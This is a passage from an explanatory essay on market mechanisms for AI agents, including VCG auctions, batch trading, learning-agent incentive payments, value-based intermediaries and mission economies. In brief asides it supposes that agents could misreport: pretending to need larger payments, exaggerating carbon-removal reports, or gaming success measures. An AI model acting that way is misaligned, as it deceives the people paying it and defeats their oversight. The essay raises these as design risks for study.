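Some auctions remove the incentive to exaggerate that participants have when bargaining. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, everyone reports what each outcome is worth to them. The auctioneer picks the outcome with the highest total value and charges each participant for the loss their participation causes the others. The simplest example is the second-price auction that Miller and Drexler wanted for processor time.

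Suppose two hours of computing are for sale. One agent needs both hours and values them at $10. Two others need one hour each, which they value at $6 and $5. The two smaller bidders win because their total is $11. Without the $6 bidder, the large bidder would have won and gotten $10 of value. With the $6 bidder, the only other winner gets $5 of value, so the $6 bidder pays the $5 difference. By the same reasoning, the $5 bidder pays $4. Neither can do better by lying, because its own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays.

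Such an auction could include the people a trade would harm. If 7,000 people each report a loss of a tenth of a cent, their total loss of $7 outweighs the traders' gain of $4, and the trade does not go ahead. Nobody pays anything, because removing any one person's report would leave the result unchanged.

However, two people can easily abuse this rule. If each claims that a trade worth less than $100 would cost them $100, either claim is enough to block it without the other. Neither claim changes the outcome, so neither person has to pay. One person with two accounts can do the same. Tomašev and colleagues discuss ways to check that each account belongs to a different person, such as having people vouch for each other or scanning their irises. These checks would stop fake accounts, but not two real people who agree to lie.

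These auctions have other known limits. The seller of the computing time collected only $9, although the losing bidder had offered $10, so sellers may prefer a different auction. The auctioneer can't pass the payments on to the people harmed, because they would have a reason to exaggerate the harm. With 30 items for sale, there are more than a billion possible bundles, so the best outcome is hard to find. Reports in dollars also still give more weight to people who have more money.

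It is also hard to know how much one agent adds to or takes from the others. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) sketches payments of this kind for teams of AI agents but leaves the details to future work. Its main proposal is to call on an agent only when it is likely to add more than it costs. In a simulation, this achieved 99.5 per cent of the best possible result with about two of the eight available agents. The figure fell as low as 66 per cent when the estimates were noisy or the agents' contributions combined in less predictable ways.

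### Changing what agents learn to do

Agents that learn from experience will discover what a market rewards, whatever their owners intended. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić argue in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (2026) that market rules are therefore part of the alignment problem. Their example is stock exchanges, most of which process orders one at a time. When news breaks, the fastest trader can buy at an old price before the seller updates it. Traders therefore spend money to be a thousandth of a second faster, which does very little for anyone else.

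An exchange can collect all the orders that arrive within a short interval and treat them as simultaneous, so that traders compete mostly on price rather than speed. The drawback is that prices adjust a little less continuously. A similar rule might have helped in Magentic Marketplace, where shopping agents usually took the first offer. If the market had held all offers for a minute and shown them together, a restaurant would have gained nothing by replying a second sooner.

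Inverso and colleagues want to describe market rules in mathematical logic, so that designers can prove some things about them before any agent trades, such as that the exchange always follows its own order of priority. The same method couldn't prove that agents won't learn to manipulate the market, because that also depends on the agents. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments. Better trading rules also mainly protect the people who trade, so even a perfectly fair auction for computing time wouldn't reduce the noise for people living near the data center.

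*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) applies the idea inside a single AI system. The system's parts would compete for resources, which would reveal the burden each part places on the others. The paper uses Coase's reasoning about firms to explain why the system shouldn't have too many parts, because running the competition also takes computing power.

Another approach is to pay learning agents to take account of others. In the model of Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, an agent's actions affect both its own reward and that of a second party, which Helou calls the principal. Here the principal is whoever feels the effects, and need not be the agent's owner. It can offer a payment for each action:

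agent's total reward = its own reward + payment

principal's total reward = its own reward − payment

Suppose one action gives the agent 5 and the principal nothing, while another gives the agent 3 and the principal 6. Without a payment, the agent chooses the first, for a total of 5. If the principal pays the agent slightly more than 2 to take the second action, the agent switches and the total rises to 9. The principal doesn't know at the start how much is enough, so it tries different payments in a first phase and uses what it has learned in a second.

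Helou proves that the average loss from choosing worse actions shrinks towards zero over time, provided the agent explores its options and learns reasonably well which are most rewarding. An agent that works out the purpose of the first phase might pretend to need larger payments. The payments in the model also can't be negative, so the party that suffers the harm has to pay the agent that causes it. That suits an insurer offering discounts to careful customers, one of Helou's examples. It doesn't help people with no money who live beside a power station, unless a government pays on their behalf.

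### Paying for results instead of purchases

Some harms fall on the buyer, as with the man who paid $30 a month for a game he later thought was worth $2. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI-run "market intermediaries" for such cases. An intermediary would represent thousands of customers and pay suppliers according to how much they had improved the customers' lives, judged by the customers' own values. A gym would earn money when its members stayed healthy, not just because they had forgotten to cancel. The game company would get $2 for something that costs $5 to run, so it would have to improve the game or stop selling it.

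The intermediary first has to find out what people value. Edelman and colleagues describe a method in which an AI model interviews people about a difficult choice and asks what they would consider in making it. When the question was how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl thinking about an abortion, some people began with a slogan or a Bible verse, but after reflection talked about whether she could consult people with more life experience. Participants then judged which values were wiser in which situations. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

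Agreeing on values is easier than measuring whether a company has served them. A gym could raise its score by recruiting people who were already healthy, so the intermediary would have to estimate how members would have done without the gym. Suppliers would also learn to influence the measurements, just as the tutoring agent could coach pupils for its examiner. Somebody could also bribe the intermediary, since it is an agent too. Edelman and colleagues raise several of these problems as open questions and describe such work as still mostly theoretical.

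An intermediary paid by customers also has little reason to protect anyone else. Edelman and colleagues' other suggestion, a higher tax on activity that harms people, could do more for outsiders. The tax could cover addictive products and perhaps financial speculation that only moves money from one person to another. But the tax office would have to decide which products are bad for people, and the companies selling them would dispute its decisions.

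### Public missions and separate currencies

Governments can also buy agents' work on behalf of everyone. Tomašev and colleagues discuss "mission economies", in which agents earn money by helping to reach a public goal such as slowing climate change or preventing a pandemic. Governments could use them to fund safety research that no single company would fund. The government would set the goal, and the agents would choose their own methods and trade with one another.

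Mission economies haven't yet produced much in many of the areas where people have proposed them. Tomašev and colleagues report five criticisms: missions can oversimplify what is good, rely too much on orders from the top, consult too few kinds of people, favour particular companies and have unintended effects. A mission to cut emissions, for example, could slow growth in poor countries. Agents can also exploit the measure of success. If a government pays for each tonne of carbon that an agent reports removing, some agents will find it cheaper to exaggerate their reports than to remove the carbon.

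Public money can also reach people who can't bid. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents could spend only on shared resources such as computing time. As with McAllester's equal basic income, nobody should then have reason to envy another person's purchases, which the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called the envy test. A patient with no dollars could bid for the computing time needed to make her medicine, though she would still be at a disadvantage if she needed more than other people or if her agent was worse at bidding.

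The currency works only if it stays separate from ordinary money. If people can sell it freely, the rich can buy it from the poor, and the outcome again depends on who has more money. But a ban on selling stops a poor person from exchanging computing time she doesn't need for food that she does. Tomašev and colleagues mention a compromise from local community currencies, which allow exchange up to a low limit.

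A separate currency could also stop a crash among agents from spreading. Tomašev and colleagues compare such a market to a sandbox, an enclosed space for safe experiments. It can't be completely closed, because agents that never dealt with the outside world would be useless to people. The researchers recommend trying small versions first, such as managing a university campus's electricity or sharing out water in a farming district. These trials would show how the rules work, but they would show less about what happens when someone can make a fortune by getting around them.

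### Who would keep the rules in place?

Nearly all these remedies need a government to collect the charge, enforce the contract, decide who starts with which right or make companies use the auction. Agents can enforce some norms by refusing to deal with selfish partners, but in Chassang's farming game this enforcement faded too. Krier agrees that courts have to enforce the agents' bargains, and that a state has to forbid some things outright, such as releasing a deadly virus, rather than let anyone buy permission to do them.

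One law can replace many separate bargains. If the harmful trade happens a million times, each of the 7,000 outsiders loses $1,000, and a single vote for a $7 charge on each trade would protect them all. But the political contest has much the same weakness as the original bargain. The traders gain $4 million from these trades, and if a few companies make most of them, each has a lot to spend on lobbying, while each outsider has a reason to leave the campaigning to others.

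Krier hopes AI will help here too, by telling scattered people what they lose from a policy and bringing them together. Agents could also audit public spending and look for signs of corruption. This would make it harder to weaken a rule quietly. But he admits that no outside court can hold a government to its promises, so those in power can always take back a right they have granted. If people's share of income falls, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the companies that want weaker rules will also have more money to spend on getting them.

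Competition between countries adds to the difficulty because, as in Critch's story, a country with strict rules may lose business to one with looser rules. Charges on local noise are easier to keep, since a data centre can't escape them without moving. A charge on software that can run anywhere would probably need an agreement between countries.

Rules last longer when many people notice how they benefit from them. If a government charges $3 for each of a million trades that do $3 of harm, it can pay each of the 7,000 outsiders about $430, and they will object if someone tries to abolish the charge. The $7 charge is harder to defend because it stops the trades and so raises no money, and the people it protects may never learn how much harm it prevented.
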